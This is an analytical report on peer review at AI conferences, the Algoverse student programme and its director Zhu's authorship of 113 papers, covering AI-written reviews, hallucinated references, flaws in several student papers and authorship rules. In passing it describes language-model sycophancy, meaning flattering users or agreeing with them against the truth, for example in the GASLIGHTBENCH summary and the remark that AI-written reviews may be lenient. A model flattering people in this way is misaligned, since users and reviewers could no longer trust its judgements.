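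Reviewers seem to be better at recognising bad papers than at ranking good ones. In 2021 each committee picked between 25 and 29 of the shared papers for a special presentation, and they agreed on only three. Among papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers, many of which came out elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations.

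The main conference still screens out weaker papers more effectively than a workshop does. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates the main conference using a model fitted to the two experiments. In the simulation, a paper from the weaker half of submissions had about a 5% chance of acceptance, and such papers made up about a tenth of those accepted. The simulation defines quality as whatever reviewers agree on, so it can't show whether their shared taste is right. But a workshop that accepts 77% of submissions would have to accept 54% of the weaker half to fill its places, even if its reviewers ranked every paper perfectly and accepted all of the better half.

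A workshop would nevertheless look more consistent if someone repeated the experiment there. If two committees each accepted 77% of papers at random, each would accept about 77% of the papers the other had accepted, so high agreement at a workshop would not be evidence of careful reviewing.

#### Reviews written by language models

Some reviewers at the large conferences now have a language model write their reviews. The best-known estimate comes from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and ran it on the reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-written and that more than half showed some use of AI. ICLR's rules let reviewers use a language model for spelling and grammar but treat a fully generated review as a possible ethics violation.

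False alarms probably don't explain the 21%. When Pangram tested its detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT's release, the detector classed none as fully AI-written. The company puts its overall false alarm rate at one in 10,000. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the detector would have wrongly flagged only about 600 of the roughly 60,000 remaining reviews.

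However, the test on reviews from 2022 can't show how the detector treats a reviewer who reads the paper, makes notes and has a language model turn them into prose. ICLR's organisers were cautious for this reason, and in their retrospective they called the accuracy of such detectors "far from perfect". They ran two detectors, told area chairs only about reviews that both had flagged as entirely AI-written, and let the chairs judge whether those reviews were poor. About a fifth is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews that a language model mostly wrote, but it is less certain how many reviewers also let the model judge the paper.

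Emi thinks many did, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and language models tend to flatter. That is plausible, but reviewers who use AI to save effort may also be more lenient. Either way, a paper that gets such a reviewer seems to have a slightly better chance of acceptance.

There is also evidence from conference organisers who do not sell detectors. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that ICML, another large machine learning conference, rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken its rules on language models. These reviewers were required to review because they had submitted papers.

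#### Invented references and unchecked code

Reviewers also miss errors that anyone could find by looking up a reference. The analysis of NeurIPS papers that Fortune reported came from GPTZero, another company that sells AI detection. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed 100 hallucinated references, which they report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. One paper had 13 of these references, and some references listed authors called "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname".

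These findings are more reliable than a judgement about who wrote a text, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. GPTZero's software searches the web and academic databases for each reference, and Goldman reports that an employee then checked every one it flagged. The manual check matters because a similar system used by ICLR wrongly flagged real papers whose foreign-language titles had been translated by the authors citing them. ICLR therefore had at least three people check each suspect submission before rejecting it.

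GPTZero's count is probably a minimum, since the company published only previously unreported cases that it had confirmed. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found a larger problem, estimating that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers of 2025 had at least two references that were likely hallucinated. It counted nonexistent works and seriously wrong author lists, but not ordinary slips such as a wrong year. Checking cost about four cents per paper at one conference, so organisers could easily afford routine checks.

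The NeurIPS board told Fortune that about 1.1% of papers would be affected on GPTZero's figures, and that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. An author might, for example, have described a real work to a language model and asked it to format the entry. This is a fair point about the results, but it is less reassuring about the reviewing, because NeurIPS had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations.

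None of these scans covered workshop papers, whose reviewers have less time. They also didn't examine any code, so they don't directly test Farid's charge of vibe coding. Main-conference review is a weak check on code too, because NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read the supplementary material, where authors usually put their code. A paper with faulty experiments can therefore be accepted at either a workshop or the main conference if its text is convincing.

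## What is known about the quality of the papers

Farid called the papers a "disaster", but the most specific criticism comes from an anonymous reader on r/MachineLearning, who checked four papers and reported faults in all of them. The evidence in the programme's favour consists of distinctions from workshop organisers, citations by outside researchers, a few papers at selective conferences and OpenAI's use of one paper in a benchmark.

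### The four papers checked on Reddit

The reader found identical results tables for two opposite experimental conditions in one paper, and 711 broken prompts in another paper's dataset, which people had supposedly reviewed. The other complaints were about methods attributed to the wrong paper or to no paper at all, and references that looked suspect. In his replies to the Guardian and on LessWrong, Zhu discussed the programme in general but did not address these papers.

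The paper with the identical tables is probably *User Confidence-Fueled Stereotypes*, which is on Algoverse's October list. The paper adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of unconscious bias, to measure bias in language models. It then adds a user who is confident about a particular association, to see whether the model's answers shift. It reports that where a model had a clear bias, the user's confidence reversed it.

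Identical tables would be a serious fault in such a paper. If the two conditions compared a user who believed a stereotype with a user who believed its opposite, the finding depends on the difference between the tables. Separate runs of a language model would almost never match in every figure, so someone most likely pasted one table twice. That would be an innocent mistake, but the paper would be missing the results for one condition.

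The abstract on the NeurIPS site contains no tables, so it can't settle the matter. Its errors, including "the the", "it's bias" and "seeing which whether or not", show that nobody proofread it carefully. People make such slips far more often than language models do, so the students probably wrote the abstract themselves, but this doesn't show who wrote the code.

The paper with the broken prompts is probably *GASLIGHTBENCH*, a test of sycophancy, which is a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. The authors asked about easily verified facts using flattery, false citations or wording that assumed a wrong answer. The version on the NeurIPS site has 24,160 single prompts and 720 four-turn conversations. Its abstract lacks some wording that the reader quoted, so the reader may have seen another version. The reader is the only source for the figure of 711.

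If the dataset was the same size, the 711 broken prompts would be 2.9% of the single prompts. The models answered 92% to 98% of the single prompts correctly, so broken prompts could account for a good part of the 2% to 8% of errors that the benchmark was measuring. The prompts use ten families of rewording, with about 2,400 prompts in each if the families are equal in size. If a single faulty template had produced all 711, the damage would be greater, affecting almost 30% of one family.

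The figure also casts doubt on the human review. Someone who read 100 random prompts would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one broken one. Either the review was very light, or the reviewers overlooked broken prompts, or they and the reader disagree about what counts as broken. At ten seconds per prompt, a full review would have taken 67 of the 126 to 408 hours that an Algoverse student team has for everything besides lectures.

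The complaints about credit matter less for the results. A paper can attribute a method to the wrong source and still apply it correctly, although the mistake suggests that its authors don't know the earlier work well. Suspect references could mean that a language model wrote part of the text, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the paper. GPTZero's cofounder told Fortune that around half of the NeurIPS papers with hallucinated citations seemed to be AI-generated or to involve heavy use of AI, which leaves around half that did not.

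### How much four papers can show

The reader says that the four papers were chosen at random. If so, the faults found in all four imply, with 95% confidence, that at least about 47% of all the papers are flawed. If the share were lower, the chance of drawing four flawed papers in a row would be below 5% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

That calculation is valid only if the reader chose the papers at random and defined "flawed" beforehand, and the reader documented neither. The reader could also have looked through more papers than they reported. If only a fifth of the papers had such faults, someone who read 20 of them would find at least four flawed ones about 59% of the time. There is no particular reason to think the reader did this, but nobody can rule it out.

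The definition of a flawed paper matters even more. Duplicated tables and hundreds of broken prompts could change a paper's findings, but a misattributed method usually wouldn't. If only two of the four papers had faults that serious, the same kind of calculation would put the share of seriously flawed papers at about 10% or more. Readers who already suspect a paper mill may also count small mistakes they would forgive elsewhere.

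For comparison, Plushcap, a site that summarises technical content, reports that a Hugging Face project used AI agents to reproduce papers from ICML. The project found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23% of the papers it examined, and at least one verified claim in 51%. Confirmed problems included a flawed theorem and a mismatch between the formula in a paper and the one in its code. At a rate of 23%, four papers chosen at random would all contain a falsified or contested claim only about once in 360 draws.

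If the reader's sample was fair, Algoverse's papers are probably worse than ICML's. But the two checks were for different things, and ICML is a selective conference, so a workshop would be a better comparison. The Hugging Face project also found that some of its own claimed falsifications were wrong. Some of the reader's complaints could be wrong too, and the students haven't publicly answered them.

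The four-paper check is good evidence that some faulty papers got through. It is poor evidence of how many did.

### Distinctions, citations and PaperBench

The four papers with distinctions make up about 7% of the 54 on Algoverse's October list. Three of them appeared at two workshops each, and two of those three received a distinction at both. The third, about how language models reason internally without writing out their steps, was a spotlight at one workshop and an ordinary paper at the other. This is fairly good agreement compared with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which the committees rarely picked the same papers for special presentation, but it covers only three papers, and the labels come from Algoverse's own list.

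*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* has the best record of the four, with a spotlight at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and a talk at UniReps. It is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. A 2026 paper by outside researchers, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites it. The 2026 paper's reference list has explanatory notes on some entries but not this one, so the entry doesn't show whether that paper built on the work or only listed it as related.

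Algoverse says on its home page that researchers at Microsoft, Google, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, Oxford and the University of Washington have cited AAVENUE, which tests whether language models do worse on African American Vernacular English than on standard English. Algoverse doesn't say how many papers cited it, and a single paper with authors from several institutions could account for several of those names. Still, people outside the programme evidently found a use for the test. AAVENUE also got into a NeurIPS track for high school students that, according to Algoverse, accepted 5% of entries.

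Algoverse says that OpenAI "handpicked" 20 papers from ICML and NeurIPS for PaperBench, its benchmark of whether AI agents can replicate published AI research. According to Algoverse, one of them was *Semantic Self-Consistency*, by four of its students, and OpenAI contacted one of the students to collaborate. But OpenAI describes the benchmark's 20 papers as spotlights and orals from ICML 2024. *Semantic Self-Consistency* was at a NeurIPS workshop on mathematical reasoning, so it more likely belongs to the separate development set, which people use to build and tune their agents before the real test.

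Being in a development set is still a form of recognition, because a replication benchmark needs papers with clear methods and experiments that someone can run again. OpenAI apparently thought this paper qualified, though that doesn't mean OpenAI had confirmed the results. The paper appears to be the one DBLP lists as *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning via Weighted Reasoning in Self-Consistency*. Self-consistency means asking a language model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The students' version weights the answers according to the reasoning behind them.

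AAVENUE and *Semantic Self-Consistency* date from 2024, before Algoverse grew from seven NeurIPS papers a year to 60. They show what the programme could do when it was much smaller, but they are weak evidence of the quality of a typical 2025 paper.

A few of the 2025 papers have passed stricter review than a workshop's. DBLP lists NovelHopQA, which tests whether language models can connect several facts across long passages of fiction, in the main proceedings of EMNLP. EnDive, which tests language models on five dialects of English, is in that conference's companion volume. According to EnDive's abstract in the ACL Anthology, the authors had a language model rewrite existing tests in each dialect, guided by examples from native speakers, and removed translations that were nearly identical to the original. Human judges gave the translations average scores of at least 6.02 out of 7 for faithfulness,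 fluency and formality. All seven models tested did consistently worse on the dialects than on standard English.

EnDive is careful work for beginners, and its human check addresses the objection that a language model might have written bad dialect. But the same student is the first author of EnDive, AAVENUE and NovelHopQA, so much of Algoverse's strongest work may reflect one unusually able student more than the course.

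### A closer look at three papers

#### Hints for a simulated doctor

*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) appears twice on Algoverse's list, both times as a spotlight. Zhu is its last author. The paper is about whether a hint at the right moment can change the diagnosis that a group of AI agents reaches. Each agent was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with its own role. A "doctor" questioned a "patient" for ten turns and could then consult a "specialist" for up to five more. Another agent supplied test results.

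After every turn, the doctor agent gave its best diagnosis. The students converted each diagnosis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the previous one by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a low value means the diagnosis changed a lot. The students ran 214 cases from MedQA, a public set of medical questions, and defined a "fault point" as a turn with a similarity in the lowest tenth, below 0.5462. They then reran some of the cases and, at the fault point, gave the doctor agent a hint that steered it towards a right or wrong branch of medicine, with or without reasons.

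The hints came from a fifth agent that had been given the correct diagnosis, so the "human interventions" in the title were simulated. The experiments took about 30 hours and cost $150 in model usage fees, which helps explain how a student team could manage them.

Without a hint, the doctor agent was right in 50% of cases. A correct hint raised this to 56%, or to 60% if the hint included reasons, and a wrong hint lowered it to 48% with or without reasons. The paper describes these effects as nearly symmetrical, but the gains of 6 and 10 points are much larger than the loss of 2.

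The samples are also very small. A related test of nine cognitive biases used 50 cases and had the same 50% baseline. If the hints were tested on those 50 cases too, the loss was one case and the larger gain was five. At best, five cases changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

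Another experiment used 25 cases that had a fault point in both phases of the conversation. The table shows how often the doctor agent's first choice of diagnosis was right.

| Hint | Patient phase | Specialist phase | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Correct, with reasons | 64% | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong, with reasons | 32% | 48% | 36% |

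In this smaller test, each case accounts for four percentage points of accuracy. Wrong hints lowered accuracy in all six combinations, by as much as 28 points. Correct hints raised it in two, made no difference in three and lowered it in one. On these figures, wrong hints hurt accuracy more than correct hints helped it, the opposite of the pattern in the larger test.

The abstract nevertheless gives the loss from wrong or biased hints as at most 6%. That figure matches the test of cognitive biases, where the worst result was 44% against a baseline of 50%, but not the 25-case experiment, where the losses were far larger. The discussion also describes the specialist phase as more vulnerable to wrong hints, although the losses were bigger in the patient phase.

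Anyone can find these errors by comparing the text with the tables. They appear in the September 2026 version, about a year after two workshops apparently singled the paper out. The basic idea is still reasonable, and wrong hints probably do mislead the system, but none of these comparisons shows that the timing matters. To test this, the students would have to give the same hint at an ordinary turn and see whether it had less effect.

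#### A shortcut for fine-tuning

*Task Matrices* is a better example of what a workshop is for. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further so that it does better on a particular task. This changes the vectors by which the model represents its inputs. If *h* is the vector for some input before fine-tuning and *h′* the one after it, the students look for a single matrix *W* such that

*W h* ≈ *h′*

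for many different inputs. If such a matrix exists, multiplying the original model's vectors by it should give some of the benefit of fine-tuning without changing the model itself.

The workshop abstract of *Task Matrices* reports mixed results on four models. Accuracy came close to fine-tuning on some datasets and improved only marginally on others. The later version, *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer* (2025), covers ten image and text datasets. In that version, the method did better than linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the original model's vectors) and sometimes approached the accuracy of fine-tuning.

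Linear probes are a sensible comparison because they take little compute and most researchers would try them first. The claim is also suitably modest. The main practical limit is that learning *W* presumably requires vectors from an already fine-tuned model, so the method saves work only if *W* can be reused elsewhere.

The later version lists two authors from Algoverse and a senior author from Brown University, but not Zhu. The paper is good evidence that Algoverse students can produce serious research, but it can't be counted toward Zhu's own total.

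#### A citation checker without a score

CoVeGAT, which does list Zhu as an author, describes a system that checks whether a quotation supports the claim that cites it. Its dataset has 500 genuine pairs of claims and quotations and 500 false ones made by changing small details. The system breaks each claim and quotation into subject, verb and object, has a language model check them, and passes the result to a neural network, which decides whether the quotation supports the claim.

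According to the abstract in the ACL Anthology, some existing language models reached 82.5% accuracy on this dataset, and a simple baseline reached 96.4%. The abstract gives no figure for CoVeGAT. The paper concludes that simple methods are powerful. The baseline may instead have scored well because the false quotations contain some telltale pattern, which a simple classifier could learn without checking whether a quotation supports anything. The comparison may also have been unequal, because the language models saw no examples beforehand, while a classifier like the baseline normally needs training on some.

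CoVeGAT appears in the proceedings of two workshops in the ACL Anthology, with the same abstract in both. One version has eight authors and the other has six. The full texts may differ, but a count of publications would include this project twice.

Small datasets are common in the programme's other papers too. VariantBench, a test of how language models interpret genetic variants, used 100 variants, and FrontierScience Bench tested whether models could predict the missing methods of 88 AI papers. With 100 items and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Some datasets are small for a good reason. Only 412 phrases were available for a study of Comanche, an endangered language, and even a collection that small may be useful when so little exists.

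### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody appears to have published a blind comparison of Algoverse's papers with other workshop papers. For such a study, researchers would draw a random sample from a complete list of Algoverse's papers and match each sampled paper with another from the same workshop. Assessors would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious fault and read copies without the authors' names.

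Blinding would take some care, because anyone can find a paper's authors by searching for its title, and checking references also requires searching. One person could check the references while others judged the experiments from the anonymous copies and promised not to look the papers up.

The sample would have to be much larger than four. Suppose that 47% of Algoverse's papers and 23% of the others had serious faults. The study would need about 58 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Algoverse's October list has only 54, so the study would have to include nearly all of them and add some from other venues. One workshop wouldn't be enough, because the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took the most papers from the list and had only eight.

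Comparing Algoverse's papers with workshop papers by doctoral students and professional researchers would show how its work compares with the rest of the meeting. A fairer test of the course would be to compare them with papers by other beginners, which would show whether its students do better than people with similar experience. AI agents could rerun many of the experiments, as they did for the ICML papers, but people would still need to check the faults the agents reported.

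## Whether one person can be an author of 113 papers

Authorship rules are based on what a person did on each paper and set no yearly maximum, so Zhu could in principle be a legitimate author of all 113. But working on that many in one year leaves very little time for each, so Zhu's part in most of them was probably small. The public record doesn't show whether it was large enough to qualify as authorship.

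### What an author has to do

The best-known definition comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, everyone on the author list must:

1. make a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the paper, or review it critically for important intellectual content;
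3. approve the final version;
4. agree to answer for the whole work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation.

Someone who thought of the question and helped interpret the results could meet the first criterion without running experiments or writing code. The fourth is harder to meet than it looks, because authors should know which co-author is responsible for which part and have confidence in the integrity of those contributions.

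A supervisor can be an author, but supervising isn't enough. ICMJE says that general supervision of a research group, raising money, administrative support and proofreading don't qualify anyone for authorship on their own. People who did only these things belong in the acknowledgements, with a note of what they did, such as "served as scientific advisors". For example, the team should thank a supervisor who meets them every week, asks how things are going and encourages them to finish. A supervisor who notices that the experiment has no proper comparison, designs one and corrects the analysis in the draft is probably an author, as long as that person also approves the final paper and takes responsibility for it.

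The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, defines gift authorship in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as co-authorship given as a reward, payment or incentive to someone who did not contribute significantly. Its example is a person who reviews a paper before submission in exchange for being listed as an author. The University of Auckland's *Authorship and Publication Guidelines* use the term for listing a supervisor or head of department who doesn't meet the criteria for authorship. They also treat whether a contribution was paid or voluntary as irrelevant, so the money Zhu earns from the course neither qualifies him as an author nor disqualifies him.

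ACM has a separate term, purchased authorship, for people who pay to be listed on a paper without contributing to it. The "paper mill" label that pickuma reports is an accusation of this kind against the students, while Farid's charge about contribution concerns Zhu. Either or both could be wrong. If the students did all the research and Zhu did almost nothing, the students would be proper authors and Zhu's authorship would be a gift.

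### The rules at NeurIPS, ACL and ACM

NeurIPS has few rules about who may be an author. In its handbook for the main conference, NeurIPS (2026) makes authors responsible for all of a paper's text, figures and references, but the section for authors doesn't define how much work makes someone an author. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) covers collusion and falsified results, with penalties up to a permanent ban. It also lets the organisers treat an unlisted contributor as an author if they believe the person stayed off the list to escape the policy, but it has no corresponding rule for listed authors who did nothing.

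The handbook is for the main conference in any case, and the papers on Algoverse's list were in workshops. ICML, a sister conference of NeurIPS, is much clearer about who should be an author. In its *Publication Ethics*, it asks for the authors to be "exactly those individuals who made a significant contribution to the research" and tells them to acknowledge everyone else.

The strictest rules that clearly apply to some of Zhu's papers are those of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the society behind NAACL, EACL and EMNLP. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) adopts ICMJE's four authorship criteria almost word for word. It also applies to workshops at ACL conferences, including the student papers there. A separate ACL policy on changes to author lists, published in October 2025, requires the list to include "all (and only)" the people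 who made substantial contributions.

ACM (2023) has similar but fewer requirements. An author must have made a substantial intellectual contribution to some part of the work, helped draft or revise the paper, and accepted full responsibility for its content. USENIX (2026), another computing association, explicitly prohibits gift authorship and considers leaving out a qualified author just as unethical as adding an unqualified one. Each association's rules apply only to its own publications, but they are a good guide to what computer scientists consider acceptable.

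The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* calls the ICMJE criteria "not always practical" and notes that papers often include honorary authors who don't meet them. If Zhu didn't meet the criteria on some of his papers, he would therefore be one of many, but papers at ACL's own meetings would still have to follow ACL's rules.

### What is known of Zhu's part

Zhu has said more in public about the programme than about his own work on the papers. In the comments under Mikhail's *Roadmap* guide on LessWrong, Zhu mentioned mentorship, advising and computing power only in general terms. The reply that Landymore relays is about AI tools. Zhu did not explain in either place what he personally did on any particular paper.

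Under the ICMJE criteria, paying for computing power, like raising money, doesn't by itself qualify anyone as an author. Whether advising counts depends on the advice. Telling a team that interpretability is a promising area is general guidance, whereas suggesting the particular question that the team then tests would count towards the first criterion. Reading a draft and proposing changes to its argument would count towards the second. If Zhu did both on a paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it, he would qualify as an author even if the students did nearly all the work.

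Algoverse's company page lists Zhu as "Program Director". Seven of the nine people on the page are "Principal Investigators", the usual title for a scientist who leads a research project. This suggests that Zhu's main job is running the programme, which is closer to general supervision. But the title is weak evidence, because a Program Director can also do research. According to the same page, the other Program Director wrote a paper while at Algoverse that was a spotlight at ICML's main conference.

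The table sets out what each criterion would take and what an outsider can see.

| Criterion | What would satisfy it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution | Proposing the question, designing an experiment or interpreting the results | General descriptions of the programme |
| Drafting or critical review | Writing a section, or comments that change the argument or analysis | Nothing; drafts and comments are private |
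| Final approval | Reading the final version and agreeing to it | Zhu's name on the paper |
| Accountability | Answering questions about errors and correcting them | A general defence of the programme |

A person's name on a paper implies that they approved the final version, but it can't show how carefully they read it. Zhu is the last author of the study in which AI agents play doctor and patient. Its abstract contradicts one of its tables, and he and his co-authors all share responsibility for the mismatch. Experienced researchers miss such errors too, so this one is weak evidence about Zhu's other papers, but a senior author's critical review should catch this kind of error.

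ACL's policy gives a more practical test of accountability. Cahill and colleagues expect authors to respond in good faith to reasonable concerns about flaws after publication, and to correct or retract work if the flaws are significant. Zhu's replies don't address the faults the Reddit reader reported in four papers. Those papers were apparently not at ACL meetings, and Zhu may not have seen an anonymous comment about them. Still, a correction or a specific rebuttal would be some of the best evidence that he takes responsibility for the work.

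### The rule that makes Zhu's name optional

The LessWrong commenter who mentioned Algoverse's rule on listing Zhu didn't quote or link to it, so its wording, which matters a great deal, is unknown.

The rule might mean that each team decides whether Zhu contributed enough to be an author. That would be reasonable, because ICMJE leaves the decision to the people who did the work. It might also mean that any team can add Zhu, whatever he did. In that case the rule would conflict with ACL's policy, which requires a paper to list everyone who meets the authorship criteria and no one else. A team also can't exclude someone by withholding the draft, because anyone who made a substantial contribution to the research must get the chance to revise and approve the paper.

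Some papers don't list Zhu, including the later version of *Task Matrices*. He may have had no part in that project, or the team may have chosen not to list him. Either way, his name isn't automatically added to every paper. But the students are beginners, many of high school age, and some may add him, as head of the programme, out of politeness or because they assume that papers always include the person in charge.

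The two versions of CoVeGAT, the citation checker, have different numbers of authors. If both report the same work, at least one list breaks the "all (and only)" rule, although ACL did not publish that rule until October 2025.

### The time budget

A total of 113 papers in a year is about 2.2 a week. If Zhu spent 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of 40 hours, entirely on the papers, each would get 17.7 hours. If running the company, including recruiting students and hiring mentors, took half of that time, each paper would get just under nine hours. A founder may well work 60 hours a week, which would raise these figures to about 27 and 13 hours.

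Some of the 113 papers were probably accepted twice and counted twice. If the 89 at NeurIPS were about 76 separate papers, the yearly total falls to about 100, and the first figure rises from 17.7 to 20 hours per paper. Zhu may also have done some of the work in 2024, though he presumably spent part of 2025 on papers that came out later.

Whether this is enough depends on how much an author must do:

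- **A thin contribution.** Two hours on the design, three on a draft and one on the final version would make six hours per paper, or 678 hours for all 113. That is about a third of a 2,000-hour year, so it is possible.
- **Close mentoring.** At the 33 hours per project in Student Research Accelerator's job advert, 113 papers would take 3,729 hours, nearly two full working years.

The six hours, which are only an illustration, would be 1.5% to 5% of the 126 to 408 hours that a student team has for its project outside lectures. Someone who puts in a small share of the hours can still contribute a lot, because one good idea in the first meeting can decide whether a project works. But few people could supply an idea that good 113 times in a year and also follow each project closely enough to know whether it was carried out properly.

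The yearly average also understates the workload in the busiest weeks. Most drafts for NeurIPS workshops would have needed attention shortly before the deadlines in late August and early September. Reading and approving 76 papers at four hours each would take 304 hours, which is 76 hours a week over four weeks or about 51 over six. Teams from the spring may have finished earlier, which would spread the work out. Even so, some papers must have got a quick look at best, unless somebody else reviewed them.

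Every team has its own mentor, who probably did much of the work. Having mentors makes the programme workable, but it weakens the case for Zhu as an author. The mentor, who discusses the experiments with the students twice a week, has a much stronger claim than Zhu to meeting the first two criteria, and Zhu has less to contribute when the mentor does more.

### Heads of large laboratories

Farid compared Zhu's output with the number of papers Farid himself could read carefully, which is a little unfair to Zhu. Someone who has followed a project for 12 weeks already knows the question and the method, and can read the paper faster than an outsider. Many workshop papers are also short. But an author has to do more than read, so Farid's point still holds, even if the limit is somewhat higher than his comparison implies.

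Heads of large AI laboratories also sign many papers. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, reports how many ICLR 2025 submissions the most prolific authors were named on. The columns are separate rankings, so the first row may refer to three different people.

| Rank | Submissions in any position | As last author | As first author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42 | 34 | 7 |
| 25th | 21 | 13 | 4 |
| 50th | 17 | 11 | 3 |
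| 75th | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 100th | 14 | 8 | 3 |

The first author usually did most of the work. The last author is often the head of the laboratory, who may have had the original idea and provided mentorship, resources or funding, according to Marymount University. Under this convention, one senior researcher put their name last on 34 submissions to a single conference. Zhong notes that authors with very high totals are rarely first or last author on nearly as many papers, and thinks it unlikely that they are core contributors to all of them.

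In 2018, Ioannidis and colleagues defined hyperprolific authors as those with more than 72 papers in a calendar year, or about one every five days. Zhu's claimed total is more than one and a half times that. The comparison is loose, though, because the kind of bibliographic database they used mostly leaves out workshop papers that were not formally published.

Comparing Zhu's papers with the ICLR figures has similar problems. Zhu's 113 are supposed to be accepted papers from a whole year, mostly at workshops. The 42 are full-length submissions to one conference, and ICLR will have rejected many of them. At NeurIPS's 24.5% acceptance rate, about ten of the 42 would be accepted. But the same person may submit dozens more papers to NeurIPS and ICML that year, though some would be resubmissions of rejected papers. A full conference paper also usually takes more work than a 12-week student project.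 Counting papers therefore makes Zhu look more productive than the busiest laboratory heads, even though his papers may represent less research than theirs.

One of Algoverse's own principal investigators, who leads research at Meta, advertises a more ordinary total of "30+ top conference papers" on its staff page. Zhu advertised more than 100 in a year. The difference has much more to do with what each of them counts, and with the number of teams behind Zhu, than with how hard they work.

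Zhu's position also seems harder than a professor's. Doctoral students stay for years and need less help as they go on, while Algoverse takes in new beginners every session. A laboratory usually works on related problems, which lets its head judge a new project quickly. The papers Algoverse listed for NeurIPS 2025 deal with genomic language models, microscope images of diseased organs, self-driving cars on rural roads, and question answering in Tamil and Yoruba, among many other subjects. If Zhu is an author on most of them, he would have needed a working knowledge of several fields to review them critically.

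A laboratory head may also have contributed years before a project began by choosing the research programme, raising money and training people. That is a better argument for credit than for authorship, because ICMJE's rule about general supervision applies to professors too. If a laboratory head signs 34 papers without doing much on them, those are gift authorships too. The reply about laboratories is a good answer to anyone who thinks Zhu is doing something unheard of, but it doesn't show that he or the professors earned a place on each paper.

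Farid's conclusion is still too strong if he meant that Zhu can't have contributed to any of the papers. Zhu could easily have worked hard on 10 or 20 of them. He could also, on the arithmetic, have done a little on all 113. But it seems very unlikely that he made a substantial contribution, in the ordinary sense of those words, to every one while running the company.

### Who could settle the question

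ICMJE wants the people who do the research to agree on who the authors are, ideally while they are still planning it. If they can't agree, the institution where they did the work should investigate, not the journal's editor. That makes sense at a university, which can ask someone outside the professor's group to investigate. The students did this research through Algoverse, so the institution would be the company that Zhu runs.

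At ACL, the Publication Ethics Committee or the organisers of a meeting can approve the removal of an author. But one of the paper's own authors has to ask, so a critic like Farid couldn't start the process, and a student would have to challenge the head of the programme.

Zhu could settle much of this question himself by publishing statements of who did what on each paper. ICMJE strongly encourages journals to adopt a policy on such statements, and some journals already publish them for each author. The statements don't settle how much work is enough for authorship, but they would let readers judge for themselves. For an Algoverse paper, the statement might list Zhu as having suggested the question, checked the results or commented on two drafts. He could support it with dated comments and earlier versions of the manuscript, and the students and the mentor could confirm it. Ten papers picked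 at random by someone outside the company would be enough for a first check.

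## Why AI conferences receive so many papers

AI conferences receive so many papers mainly because far more people are writing them. If co-authors split the credit for each paper equally, the average author produces about as many papers as before. Established researchers do write more than they used to, probably with some help from language models, and the job market gives them good reasons to.

### Submissions and reviewing hours

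Submissions to NeurIPS grew by an average of 24% a year, from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, and then by 42% to 30,709 in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing Nature, expect ICLR 2027 to receive more than 60,000 submissions.

They estimate the reviewing work by assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. The table uses the same assumptions for all four conferences.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviews | Hours | Years of full-time work |
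|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 27,000 | 55,000 | 27 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 65,000 | 129,000 | 65 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 92,000 | 184,000 | 92 |
| ICLR 2027 (projected) | 60,000 | 180,000 | 360,000 | 180 |

As a working estimate, a proper review takes two hours, excluding discussions with authors and all of the area chairs' work. Reviewers who have a language model write their reviews may spend much less.

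About three-quarters of the reviewing hours go to papers that the conference rejects, and many of those papers are resubmitted. If authors resubmitted every rejected paper until it was accepted, and each attempt had a 24.5% chance, the average paper would need about four submissions (1 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 4.1) and about 24 hours of reviewing. The true average is lower because authors give up on some papers. Resubmission adds to each year's total, but it can't explain why the totals keep rising unless authors now resubmit rejected papers more often.

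### Growth in the number of authors

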